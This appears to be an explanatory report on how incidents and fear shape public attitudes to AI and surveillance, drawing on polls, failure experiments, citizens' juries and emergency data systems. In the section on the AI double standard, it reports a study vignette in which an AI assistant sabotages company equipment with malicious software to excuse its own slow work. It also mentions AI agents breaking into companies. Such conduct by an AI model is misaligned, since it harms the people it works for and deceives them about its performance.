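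In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18–19 and 22 November, 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, although officials had found no evidence of one. Another 28% thought the outages were a coincidence, and 26% were not sure. Among people who took a side, about six in ten believed there had been a cyberattack.

The choice between coincidence and attack left out a third possibility, that several outages had a common cause but nobody intended harm. The Associated Press describes one possible cause: organisations were hurrying to patch software flaws that AI had discovered, and hurried patches can themselves cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. A voter who suspected that it had caused other outages too had no good answer,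 and may have been counted in the 26% or the 46%.

Rasmussen's results also do not measure how many people blamed AI. Someone can suspect a foreign government or a criminal gang without thinking that either used AI. But people who have heard for months about AI agents breaking into companies may be quick to connect AI with the next unexplained failure. That would be partly reasonable here, since AI was indirectly linked to the outages through patching and had changed the conditions in which engineers were working. Still, if people lost confidence after the outages, they would be reacting to suspicion rather than to a demonstrated failure of AI.

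The Economist/YouGov poll of 20–23 November interviewed 1,623 citizens. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65% were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on computer systems in the United States, including 27% who were very worried. The belief that outages had become more frequent at least matched that month's news. The level of worry is harder to interpret, because Americans had reasons to fear cyberattacks long before November. Attributing any of the 65% to the outages would require results for the same question from October.

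The poll also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. In YouGov's list of results, these two questions directly follow seven about airline safety, air traffic control, the outages and cyberattacks. If respondents answered in that order, they had just spent several minutes thinking about computer failures before the AI questions. A rise from October could then reflect question order as well as the outages, even though the wording was the same. Pollsters could test this by asking half of the respondents about AI first.

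On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Polls on the public's reaction are still to come, and the November survey will be the most recent baseline for both AI and cyberattacks. If the outages had temporarily raised worry when the November survey was taken, a December poll could show no change even if the announcement alarmed people, because one fear would have replaced another.

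## Experiments on failure and threat

The 2026 polls could not separate the effect of the AI break-ins from that of the election campaign, because everyone lived through both. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads about a failure, so a campaign should affect those who read about it and those who don't equally, apart from chance.

Some experiments show people a failure and test whether they turn against the technology. Others make a threat prominent and test what people will give up to counter it. Many report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers vary). If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that a random person from the higher-scoring group will give a higher answer than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were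 no effect.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known failure experiments predate today's AI and used a simple statistical formula. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, another saw the formula's forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the formula's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

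The formula would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the formula was between 3.0 and 3.2 in the groups that had not seen its forecasts and between 2.5 and 2.6 in those that had, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

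The effect on confidence was smaller, with a d of about 0.45, when 1,036 people online ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The formula's average error was about half that of the participants. Among people who thought the formula more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it at work, mistakes included, bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

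Part of the lost confidence was justified. People with no practice expected the formula to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had watched it make predictions expected about 15, which was still too high. Expectations for human forecasters also halved after practice, from about 17 states to 8. On this measure, people judged the formula no more harshly than themselves. The evidence of a double standard comes from the confidence ratings and the bets.

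Later work found limits to the effect. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews experiments in which people had no preference between a human and an algorithmic adviser until they saw one make mistakes. They then reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human, unless the algorithm could learn. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People usually don't have that option when a government algorithm calculates their benefits, though a forecaster may.

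*Human Learning about AI* (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. When an AI fails at a task that is easy for humans, people take this as strong evidence that it performs badly overall, although an AI can fail at simple tasks and do well at difficult ones. A small but silly error could therefore damage an AI's reputation more than a larger error on a hard problem.

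### From one government algorithm to another

Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence in the same formula that had made the mistakes. Spillover is a change in attitudes toward systems or makers that were not involved in a failure. It matters more for governments, because an error in one agency could reduce trust in all the others. Longoni and colleagues tested for spillover in 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total.

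In one experiment, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The table shows the results of this and four similar experiments.

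| Participants | Number | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Nationally representative US sample, social security | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Technology workers, benefit fraud | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Online volunteers, unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
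| Parents and expectant parents, family benefits | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

Technical knowledge made little difference. The gap was about as large among technology workers as in the general sample, and scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms did not predict its size.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are, so one algorithm's failure seems to reveal more about the rest. To test this, they told some participants that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the rating of expected failure for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the rating for a person. Human oversight also lowered the rating, which was 4.30 when an algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 when it would decide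 alone.

However, everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so there is no baseline. Without the Arkansas story, people might have rated Kentucky's algorithm at, say, 4.9 and its human official at 4.4. The story could then have raised both ratings by the same amount, and the gap would reflect an existing suspicion of algorithms. The experiment with different contractors counts against this explanation, because a general suspicion should have persisted after people learned that algorithms differ. But that message also almost implied that the first failure was irrelevant.

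The missing baseline is a bigger problem for the most striking result. In an experiment with 200 people, trust in a Rhode Island police department averaged 2.52 out of 7 when an algorithm had failed elsewhere and the department used one to monitor and prevent child abuse. Trust averaged 4.02 when a person had failed and the department used a person for the job. The difference is large (d = 1.13), but many people would probably distrust a police algorithm in this role without hearing of any failure. Longoni and colleagues attribute only 0.36 of the 1.5-point gap to the expectation that the second algorithm would fail too.

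People also said they would be less willing to apply for benefits they needed when an algorithm had failed and their own state used one. The effect was 0.27 in a nationally representative sample and 0.55 among parents. An agency could therefore lose applicants partly because of another agency's mistake, though the experiments measured only stated intentions.

### Blaming all AIs for one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the baseline that Longoni and colleagues lacked. Participants read about an office assistant, described as either a human or an AI. In one version, to create an excuse for falling behind, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to act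 immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, with 720 people, the wrongdoing worsened ratings of both groups. Chatbot assistants in general were rated 3.93 after the bad behaviour and 2.74 after the neutral version, where higher is worse. Human assistants were rated 3.49 and 2.67. The increase was somewhat larger for chatbots, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. The rating for all AIs was 3.61 after the wrongdoing and 2.51 after the neutral version, a d of roughly 0.8. The rating for all humans barely differed, at 4.15 and 4.05. So one individual's wrongdoing affected the reputation of the whole group only when that individual was an AI.

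Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, people still thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. The double standard was that one new example changed their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans. That difference is reasonable, because people know far more about humans than about AIs.

The second experiment also changed three things at once. It named the assistant, widened the group, and asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs. Any of these could explain why the effect on humans disappeared. It might be fairer to compare two unfamiliar groups of similar size, such as hospital algorithms and hospital administrators.

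Companies have a practical interest in whether one maker's failure hurts its competitors, but Manoli and colleagues did not ask about makers. A person may think worse of AIs in general after a crash and still prefer one robotaxi company to another.

### Making a health threat prominent

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that tried to increase fear of COVID-19 and measure what people would give up in response. The researchers surveyed 13,352 people in seven countries between 30 March and 18 April 2020. Outside China, they showed a randomly chosen half of the participants a message about how an epidemic grows exponentially, can overwhelm hospitals, and can be slowed by public health measures. Everyone then answered questions about the threat to people's health, hospital capacity and civil liberties. The questions about technology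 covered phone tracking and access to personal data, not AI.

The headline results are large. Alsan and colleagues report that an increase of one standard deviation in health worry raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 percentage points and willingness to relax privacy protections by 20.3 points. It also raised interest in a contact-tracing app by 22.2 points. But the message increased worry by only 0.128 of a standard deviation. The researchers used a method called instrumental variables, which in its simplest form divides one effect by another:

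**Effect per unit of worry = effect of message on answers ÷ effect of message on worry**

Multiplying back gives the effect of the message itself, which is about 2.6 points for privacy (20.3 × 0.128), 2 points for rights and 2.8 points for the app. A government that showed people this message should therefore expect a shift of 2 or 3 points, not 20. The larger figure estimates what would happen if something made people much more worried, and it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for privacy of about 4 to 36 points.

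The method assumes that the message changed people's answers only by making them more worried. That is doubtful, because the message also explained how public health measures work. A reader could come away no more worried but more convinced that tracking infections would help. In that case, the true effect of worry would be smaller than the estimate. The result would still be evidence that such messages increase support for emergency powers, but part of the increase would come from learning about the measures.

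The app result is also less direct than it sounds. The survey asked whether people were interested in finding out more about an app, though the researchers describe this as willingness to download one. Interest in an app, support for it and use of it can change independently, as the British experience with the NHS app showed.

Average effects also hide differences between groups. Black respondents in the United States were 8 points less willing than white respondents to sacrifice their rights, and the poorest quarter of respondents were 14 points less willing than the richest. In a separate weekly survey by the same team, poorer people's answers moved closer to richer people's as worry increased. A poll taken at the height of a crisis could therefore show more agreement than one taken before or after.

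### Expiry dates and other promises

If fear makes people more willing to accept surveillance, a promise that it will end might make them more willing still. Researchers can test such promises with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented products whose features vary at random. The method resembles the paired scenarios that Schmit and colleagues used for health data. One participant might see this pair of apps and have to choose between them:

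| Feature | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Public health agency | Technology company |
| Data stored | On each user's phone | On a central server |
| Data deleted | After 14 days | No fixed date |
| App shuts down | After six months | No fixed date |

If she chooses App A, we can't tell why, because it differs from App B in every respect. Other participants see other combinations, such as an app that shuts down after six months but stores its data centrally. Across thousands of choices, the apps with and without a shutdown date will be alike on average in all other features. If people choose apps with a shutdown date 54% of the time and those without one 46% of the time, the date adds 8 points to an app's chance of being chosen. This does not mean that 54% of people would accept an app with a shutdown date, since participants had to choose one even if they disliked both.

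Zhang, Kreps, McMurry and McCain surveyed about 2,000 US adults in 2020. They asked about nine surveillance measures and ran a conjoint experiment that varied six features of an invented contact-tracing app. Only 42% wanted the government to encourage everyone to download such an app, while 57% supported expanding traditional contact tracing. Of the six features, only decentralised data storage had a statistically significant effect on how likely people said they were to download the app.

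In British surveys early in the pandemic, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found that more people accepted tracking if the government had to stop after six months and delete the data. But the researchers put this question only to people who had already rejected the scheme, so acceptance could not fall. A randomized experiment would show the time limit to some people from the start and compare their answers with everyone else's. It could also reveal whether a time limit puts some people off, for example by reminding them that governments sometimes keep emergency powers.

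That possibility is realistic, because warnings about permanence change opinion. *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reports a companion experiment with 8,196 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US. Half read about the strict measures in China and South Korea, including evidence that both countries had contained the virus. They also read warnings from groups such as Human Rights Watch that the loss of civil liberties might outlast the pandemic.

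Worry that governments would later misuse the data rose by 0.264 of a standard deviation, and willingness to sacrifice privacy fell by 0.072. The message about overwhelmed hospitals had raised the same kind of privacy index by about 0.083, using the same conversion as before. Within the same few weeks, a message about the disease and a message about lasting surveillance moved this willingness by similar amounts in opposite directions. If a government had asked for consent then, the answer would have depended partly on which message people had heard most recently.

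The fall in willingness came mainly from questions about how many lives a policy would have to save. On average, people who had read the warnings wanted phone tracking of infected people to save 55 of every 100 people who would otherwise die, compared with 51 in the control group. Neither their answers to a general question about relaxing privacy protections nor their interest in a tracing app changed significantly. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the warnings about permanence, because the same people also read about forced quarantine and house-to-house temperature checks.

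### Whether the effects would hold outside a survey

Participants usually answer within minutes of reading a few paragraphs, so the effects may be larger or smaller than in a real crisis. A real scandal involves weeks of coverage and perhaps a neighbour who was harmed, so a short text may understate its effect. But participants give the text their full attention, with no competing news and no official giving the other side, so the experiment may overstate how much a headline would affect most people.

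The pandemic experiments may understate the effect of a crisis because everyone who took part was already living through the start of COVID-19. Even people in the control group had seen plenty of alarming news, so the experiments measured the effect of one more message rather than the difference between a frightened public and a calm one.

Alsan and colleagues addressed the objection by studying real changes in danger. Their weekly survey collected 534,657 responses in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021, so they could compare answers as COVID-19 deaths in respondents' regions rose and fell. They adjusted for lockdowns, earlier deaths and differences between regions. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry linked to local deaths raised willingness to relax privacy by 12.9 points and willingness to sacrifice rights by 10.5. Both effects were smaller than those in the experiment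 but in the same direction.

As with the message, the direct effect was much smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in the researchers' measure of local deaths raised willingness to relax privacy by about 1 point. This evidence is more realistic than the experiment but less secure, because deaths were not randomly assigned, and a week with many deaths may have affected opinion in other ways, such as through local news or a politician's speech.

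In the weekly survey, the link between worry and willingness to give up rights stayed fairly constant for ten months, while worry itself rose and fell. Willingness declined between March and mid-June 2020 as infections and worry eased. If worry sustains approval, approval will tend to fall once people feel safe, even if nobody changes their mind about how much liberty a given danger justifies.

The experiments on failure have less support from outside the laboratory. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users drew strong conclusions from some unhelpful answers but not from others that were equally unhelpful, apparently depending on how much the answers resembled what a person might say. This suggests that people judge AI by human standards in real use, as they did in the laboratory.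 But these users had experienced the failures themselves rather than read about them.

Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues asked about regulation or questioned participants again later, though Manoli and colleagues suggest that future research follow up after weeks or months. Hou and colleagues tested warnings about possible dangers, not about an incident that had happened.

Researchers could measure how incident news affects support for regulation by randomly assigning people to read either a real report of an AI agent breaking into a company or an unrelated story, asking both groups about regulation, and interviewing them again a month later. After the summer of 2026, many people in the comparison group would already have heard about the break-ins, so the experiment might find little effect even if the original news had changed many minds. Researchers could reduce this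 problem by preparing the questions in advance and starting within hours of the next incident, before most people had heard about it.

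## What people conclude after time and discussion

Deliberative methods give people days to consider an issue, whereas a survey experiment records what they think a few minutes after reading a text. Organisers recruit a group that roughly matches the population, provide briefing material meant to be balanced, and bring in experts for the group to question. Participants discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator before giving their views.

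Citizens' juries and deliberative polls both work this way, but they produce different kinds of result. A citizens' jury usually has one or two dozen members, who vote and write down their recommendations and reasons. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, usually has hundreds of participants. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the event and never have to reach a joint verdict. Organisers often survey a control group that does not take part, so that they can subtract the effect of news at the time.

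A single sentence can change people's immediate answers to a poll, as KFF found when it told respondents that tracing apps could help businesses reopen. Considered opinion deserves extra weight mainly because someone who has spent a day on the arguments for an app and another on the objections should be harder to sway this way.

Deliberating is different from waiting. German acceptance of government access to medical records fell by almost half between March and November 2020 without any organised discussion. A jury can also deliberate carefully during an emergency, when its members may be as frightened as anyone else.

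### The English juries on pandemic data

In March 2020 the British government issued emergency notices under the Control of Patient Information (COPI) Regulations. These set aside the usual duty of confidentiality so that organisations could share patient records to respond to COVID-19. *The power and promise of transparency* (Laverty, Jones and colleagues, 2024) points out that there was little public consultation beforehand. A year later, three citizens' juries considered whether programmes that relied on the notices should continue. The programmes shared and analysed health data, and the juries were not asked about AI.

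*Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, a report from NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, describes three juries. The centre, a publicly funded health research partnership, commissioned them with the National Data Guardian, an official who advocates for patient confidentiality, and NHSX, then the digital policy unit of the National Health Service (NHS). One jury drew members from across England, one from Greater Manchester and one from East and West Sussex. Each had 18 places, met online for eight days between March and May 2021 and heard from 11 expert witnesses. In total, 53 jurors answered the final questionnaire.

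All three juries judged the same programmes:

- OpenSAFELY lets approved researchers analyse family doctors' records without taking the data out of the record suppliers' computer systems.
- The NHS COVID-19 Data Store and Platform combined data from across the health service to help officials plan the response, using software from the American company Palantir.
- Summary Care Record Additional Information gave staff treating a patient more detail from the family doctor's record.

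Seventy-seven percent of jurors very much supported the decision to introduce OpenSAFELY, the highest share for any programme, compared with 38% for the Data Store. A majority wanted each programme to continue for as long as it was valuable, possibly after the pandemic and for purposes other than COVID-19, ranging from 58% for the Data Store to 87% for OpenSAFELY.

Jurors' reasons had a lot to do with openness. Most considered OpenSAFELY the most transparent, trustworthy and secure of the three, and many complained that the government had told the public too little about the other two. Laverty and colleagues, who observed the small-group discussions, found that jurors wanted to know the political justification for collecting more data. The government's appeals to the greater good left people little room to express concerns and made some of them cynical. Several co-authors worked for the organisations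 that ran the juries, so the paper is not an outside evaluation.

Only 6% of jurors wanted the responsible minister or organisation to decide what happened next, and most favoured an independent body of experts and lay people. This qualifies the votes to continue, because "as long as it is valuable" is a much weaker condition if the programme's owner judges the value than if someone independent does.

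The percentages are rough because there were only 53 jurors, and the 58% support for the Data Store is 31 of them. The jurors had applied to take part, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so support among the public could be below half.

The comparison between programmes is more secure because the same jurors judged each one. At least 15 of them must have wanted OpenSAFELY to continue but not the Data Store. The closest split consistent with the totals is 22 jurors who favoured only OpenSAFELY against 7 who favoured only the Data Store, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the jurors as independent of one another, which they were not after eight days of discussion, but a panel of this size can still be useful for ranking options.

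Running three juries guards against one persuasive member deciding the outcome, but a slanted briefing could still have swayed all three because they had the same facilitators and witnesses. The organisers had a three-person oversight panel check the witnesses' slides for bias, and witnesses made changes in response. Jurors also filled in a questionnaire about bias at the end of each of the first seven days. A stronger test would give a second set of juries different witnesses, chosen by a different organiser.

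Other juries on pandemic data, run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, show how much can depend on what organisers ask. The institute's report *The rule of trust* (2022) includes the conclusion that nobody should use technology to monitor or profile individuals, or to predict or influence their behaviour. That sounds much stricter than a vote to keep three data programmes running, but the two are compatible, because people may accept a particular system whose safeguards they have examined while rejecting a general power to build others like it.

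### What happened to the programmes

People with influence over health data heard the jurors' conclusions. In July 2021, 61 people, including jurors, NHS representatives and the National Data Guardian, met online to recommend next steps. Ben Goldacre and Jessica Morley cited the juries extensively in a 2022 review for the health secretary, which advocated secure research platforms. Goldacre leads the institute behind OpenSAFELY, so he had an interest in the jurors' favourable verdict. The advisory board for the Summary Care Record used the findings to recommend changes to how the programme communicated with the public.

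It is harder to show that the juries affected whether any programme continued. According to NHS England's *Control of patient information (COPI) Notices* (2022), ministers extended the general emergency notices from March to 30 June 2022 and then let them expire. Their expiry removed the requirement to share the data, but organisations with another legal basis could continue. Pulse's *Pandemic changes to national data sharing of patient information to continue* reports that NHS England extended the change to the Summary Care Record while it considered making it permanent.

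OpenSAFELY continued under a series of shorter notices. The last, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* (2023), ran until 30 June 2023 and was meant to allow time to consult family doctors about moving the platform to a different legal basis. In June 2025 the health secretary issued directions that opened OpenSAFELY to research on other subjects. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) describes this wider service as a pilot that will end on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it.

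Allowing research on other diseases is function creep, but most jurors had been willing to accept it. The new service also keeps the main safeguards. Patient data stay in the suppliers' systems, and the service publishes a log of the code that researchers run. Because the jurors gave reasons, anyone can check whether those reasons still apply to the new service, which a poll percentage alone would not allow.

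The way the decision was made is less consistent with what the jurors wanted. Representatives of family doctors have to agree to some uses, but the health secretary issued the directions. In February 2026, the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) invited researchers to apply and listed citizens' juries among the groups whose trust the platform had earned. If these were the 2021 juries, their verdict was almost five years old by then.

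The Data Store, which had the least support, led to a larger system, the Federated Data Platform. In 2023, NHS England signed a 12-month contract to move important products developed for the pandemic from Palantir's software to the new platform. A consortium led by Palantir then won the contract for the platform, worth £330 million over up to seven years. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, reports that two parliamentary committees recommended against extending that contract beyond March 2027. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the government decided in November 2026 to keep it until 2029 and start a new tender in late 2027.

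No juror voted on the Federated Data Platform. Campaigners had expected the public to be consulted on Palantir's future role. ITPro's *Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir* reports a claim by openDemocracy, which had sued over an earlier contract, that the NHS had agreed to consult the public, including through patient juries, before extending Palantir's work beyond COVID-19. A vote by 31 of 53 people to continue the Data Store, with independent review, would be weak support for a long-term contract on a different system.

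### Deliberation about AI

The largest deliberative events on AI have involved the companies that make it. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another 1,108 people formed a control group. The table shows the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

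| Country | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |

In 2024 the same measure rose by 8 to 12 points in Nigeria, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Because the changes were all in the same direction, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could explain a single result. For example, if the American group had about 390 members and more than about a fifth of them changed their answer in either direction, its 4.6-point rise would be within the margin of error.

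The figures also don't show why people became more favourable. They may have learned about uses of AI that they had not considered, or the choice of topics may have drawn attention to benefits. Spending a weekend as a company's guest might also make people warmer toward its products. Subtracting the change in the control group would remove the effect of outside news but not the effects of these features of the event.

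Considered opinion about AI can also differ from one year to the next. After deliberation, 54.4% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In a 2025 forum with different participants, the share was either 47.2% or 44.7%, as the published figures are inconsistent. With about 390 Americans in the first group and 250 in the second, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points, so only a fall to 44.7% would be clear evidence of a change. Still, the mood of the time influences people even when they deliberate, and a favourable verdict from one year may not hold in another.

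The later event, described in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), involved more companies, with partners including Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash. Its 503 participants, from India and the United States, considered how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that agents will be in use, whereas the English jurors could say that a programme should stop. Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that announced the forum, presented it partly as a way for companies to develop products that respond to public opinion. The questions suit that aim, but the answers would be weak evidence that the public had approved the deployment of agents.

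Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* would tell a government deciding on rules more. It describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The poll covered algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, and the organisers compared the results with control groups. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The Colorado group was about as small as the three English juries combined, and any single percentage for it has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

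### How much weight considered opinion deserves

Fishkin agrees that juries are too small for anyone to establish whether their members represent the public. Deliberative polls recruit larger random samples and compare the attitudes of participants, as well as their age or education, with those of people who stayed at home. Even so, a few hundred people will include few members of most minorities. Schmit and colleagues found that support for health data use fell sharply among African Americans while the national result stayed stable. Such a fall could easily go unnoticed in a panel of 200. The organisers of the English juries recognised a similar problem and began a follow-up study with marginalised communities in Greater Manchester.

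To address the worry about biased briefings, he proposes that an advisory group with members from opposing sides approve the material. This should prevent one-sided claims, but it helps less if all the members have reasons to leave out the same option. For example, an advisory group drawn from rival AI companies might leave out a proposal to ban their products.

Critics also suspect that discussion distorts opinion by pushing groups to extremes or letting privileged members dominate. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn tested this in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using 21 deliberative polls, and found no strong or routine tendency toward either. Fishkin had an obvious interest in that result, but the study covered 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. The finding applies to events with trained moderators and confidential questionnaires, and less clearly to juries that have to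 write a joint report.

The most difficult objection is that successful deliberation makes participants unlike the public. After eight days and 11 witnesses, the English jurors knew far more about health data than their neighbours. Fishkin replies that this is the purpose of the method. Unlike an ordinary poll, which shows what people think now, a deliberative poll shows what they would think if they had a good opportunity to consider the matter.

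The reply is a convincing reason to take a panel's advice seriously, but it does not turn that advice into public approval. Suppose 40% of a city's residents support a surveillance system in a poll, and 70% of a panel support it after a weekend of discussion. An official who installs the system can say that most people who studied it were in favour, but not that most residents are, and those who object have not heard whatever changed the panel's mind. If a particular fact persuaded the panel, such as a rule that all footage must be deleted after a week, the city could publicise the rule and poll residents again. If support among residents then stayed at 40%, the panel's result would be a poor prediction of what residents think once they have the same information.

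Considered opinion would also deserve more weight if it lasted longer than an ordinary poll answer, but few projects have checked. The English jurors voted on their last day, and the July workshop covered what to do with the results but did not include a second vote. The best example of a follow-up here comes from outside AI. More than 500 American voters took part in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll on national politics, and Fishkin and colleagues surveyed them and a control group again about a year later. The two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. So a few days of discussion can have effects that last a year, but people who stay interested in politics may still change their minds about a particular policy.

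That recheck also didn't test whether opinions formed during an emergency last after it ends. The English juries finished in May 2021, when restrictions were still in force in England and the emergency notices had more than a year to run. Asking the same jurors again in 2023 would have shown whether their support for the programmes depended on the pandemic, and asking a new jury then would have shown whether other people reached the same view once the pandemic was over.

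## What became of systems introduced in an emergency

The English juries gave their views on emergency data programmes, but ministers decided what happened to the programmes. Governments elsewhere had to make the same decision about pandemic apps and other emergency systems. In the six cases covered here, officials in Singapore, France and China extended a system's life or put it to uses that people had not expected, while those in Norway, Germany and the UK closed theirs. The even split is deliberate, so it does not show which outcome is more common.

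Only the French system, which analyses camera footage, clearly relies on AI. The other five collected or processed data about infections and contacts. The French system also began with a planned event, the 2024 Olympics, though the government justified it by citing the risk of terrorism.

### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore released its TraceTogether app in March 2020 and later added a token that people could carry instead of a phone. Both kept encrypted Bluetooth records of nearby users for 25 days. A user who tested positive had to give these records to the health ministry.

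Ministers promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. According to a speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021), they had given these "blanket assurances" by mid-2020. People also had a strong incentive to join. According to the opposition leader Pritam Singh, the government tied the next stage of reopening to a 70% sign-up rate, which the programme reached on 21 December 2020, up from about 50% two weeks earlier.

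Two weeks later, the public learned that the promise was wrong. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021), speaking for the home affairs ministry, told parliament that police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the programme, admitted the next day that he "had not thought of" the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his assurance. He pointed out that police could also demand phone and bank records, and promised to shut the programme down after the pandemic.

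In February the government introduced an urgent bill that limited the use of personal data to contact tracing and the investigation of seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). Officials who misused the data could be fined up to S$20,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The bill also required agencies to delete the data after the pandemic.

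This law gave police more access than ministers had promised, but less than they legally had when people signed up, because the old power covered every kind of criminal investigation. Someone who joined because of the promise still had good reason to feel misled.

Few people formally left TraceTogether. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that 1,155 users had asked to deregister by the end of April 2021, about one in 4,300. Participation had risen from 78% of residents in early January to about 92% of people over six. These figures do not show that the public was unconcerned, because some people reportedly left their tokens at home or turned off Bluetooth, which deregistration figures would miss. From mid-May, people also needed TraceTogether to enter many public places, so later participation is even weaker evidence of approval.

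Businesses also used the apps for their own purposes. In May 2021 a driving school and two cruise lines turned away customers whose apps showed a possible exposure to the virus, although the health ministry considered these people low-risk. The cruise lines stopped doing so after the tourism board intervened.

Singapore ended its TraceTogether programme in stages. The Ministry of Health's *TraceTogether Data* (2023) reports that uploads of Bluetooth data stopped on 26 April 2022. In February 2023 the government told people they could uninstall the app, but gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic* said the system would stay ready for reactivation and the government would keep registration details such as names and phone numbers.

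Singapore dismantled the system a year later. According to its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), all the COVID-19 contact-tracing data had been deleted by 1 February 2024, except for data from a murder case in May 2020. Police will keep those records indefinitely in case of a legal challenge. Singapore broke its promise about how it would use the data but largely kept its promise to end the programme.

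### France's Olympic cameras

In May 2023 the French parliament authorised software that analyses live footage from security cameras and drones. The software alerts security staff to predetermined events, such as an abandoned bag or a sudden crowd movement. The law prohibited facial recognition and described the system as an experiment that would end on 31 March 2025, about seven months after the Paris Games.

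Parliament approved the experiment for sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, not just for the Olympics. The authorities later used it for Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. Anyone who supported it only as protection for the Games had misunderstood its scope.

The experiment had a sunset clause, a legal provision that ends a power or programme on a set date unless it is renewed. Legislators first tried to renew the experiment through a bill on transport security. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a group that campaigns against the technology, notes that the Constitutional Council rejected the extension because it had nothing to do with the original bill. The original authorisation had already expired when the Council ruled on 24 April 2025.

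Parliament then renewed the measure, which the government still called experimental, until the end of 2027 in a law preparing for the 2030 Winter Olympics. According to a report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the same bill made permanent another measure from 2024, security checks on temporary staff at transport companies.

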